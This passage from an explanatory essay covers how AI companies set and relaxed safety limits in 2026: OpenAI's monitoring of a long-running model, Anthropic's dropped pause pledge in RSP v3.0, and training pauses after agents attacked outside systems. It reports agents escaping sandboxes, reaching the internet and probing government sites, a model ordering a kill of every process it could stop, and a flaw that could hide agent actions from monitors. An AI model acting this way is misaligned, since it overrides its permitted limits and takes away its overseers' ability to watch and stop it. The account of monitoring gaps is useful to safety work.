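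OpenAI relaxed one limit partly because of test results. It had restricted access to a model built to work for long periods after the model took unwanted actions inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI described replaying a small set of those situations with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. One of the low-severity cases was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which had no effect only because it timed out. IT Brief UK reports that the first controls were deliberately conservative and that OpenAI later adjusted them to interrupt less.

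Replaying known failures is a sensible test, but a small set of them is weak evidence about new failures. The company that wanted to use the model again also decided which failures were severe.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies set limits on their own work too, and can drop them without anyone's permission. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

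In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that the capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND calls the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

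Competition also mattered. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". According to Mentat, a pause now requires Anthropic's leaders to decide that two conditions are both met. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

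Anthropic now publishes safety goals in place of the pledge and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

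None of Anthropic's reasons is evidence that its models had become more reliable. If anything, ambiguous test results are a reason for more caution. The argument about competitors is stronger, because it concerns whether a pause would work. If another company would soon build an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a pause by Anthropic would mainly change who built it first.

However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing this, and its pledge may have influenced its competitors. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The pledge was always a soft limit, since Anthropic could rewrite it, but it could still affect what people did as long as they expected the company to keep it.

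### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, after their agents attacked outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for what it does.

| Pause | What stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | After two weeks, but the largest run only on 28 August |
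| Anthropic, announced in August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Mostly after several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Training on 1 October, after 11 days |

The August pauses were narrower than some headlines implied. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products. Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models, but Anthropic itself mentions only the higher-risk environments.

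OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, before work could resume, the company had to strengthen the barriers between its experiments and the internet and extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models. If it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

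Anthropic restarted most of its environments with software that looks for escape attempts. It kept others paused until staff could review them by hand or an updated version of the software was ready. It had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, well before it disclosed the attacks. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and readmitted them only after fixing their problems.

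OpenAI's new safeguards didn't prevent the September escape. If the 30-minute rule covered the first alert, staff don't seem to have followed it, because the run continued for more than two hours afterwards.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using tools with them. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

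During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Before it resumed training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

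These tests are better evidence than a few weeks without incidents would have been, because OpenAI looked for failures and found some. It concluded only that it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so agents might still find one that is harder to exploit.

But OpenAI set the terms for ending its own pause and decided when it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.
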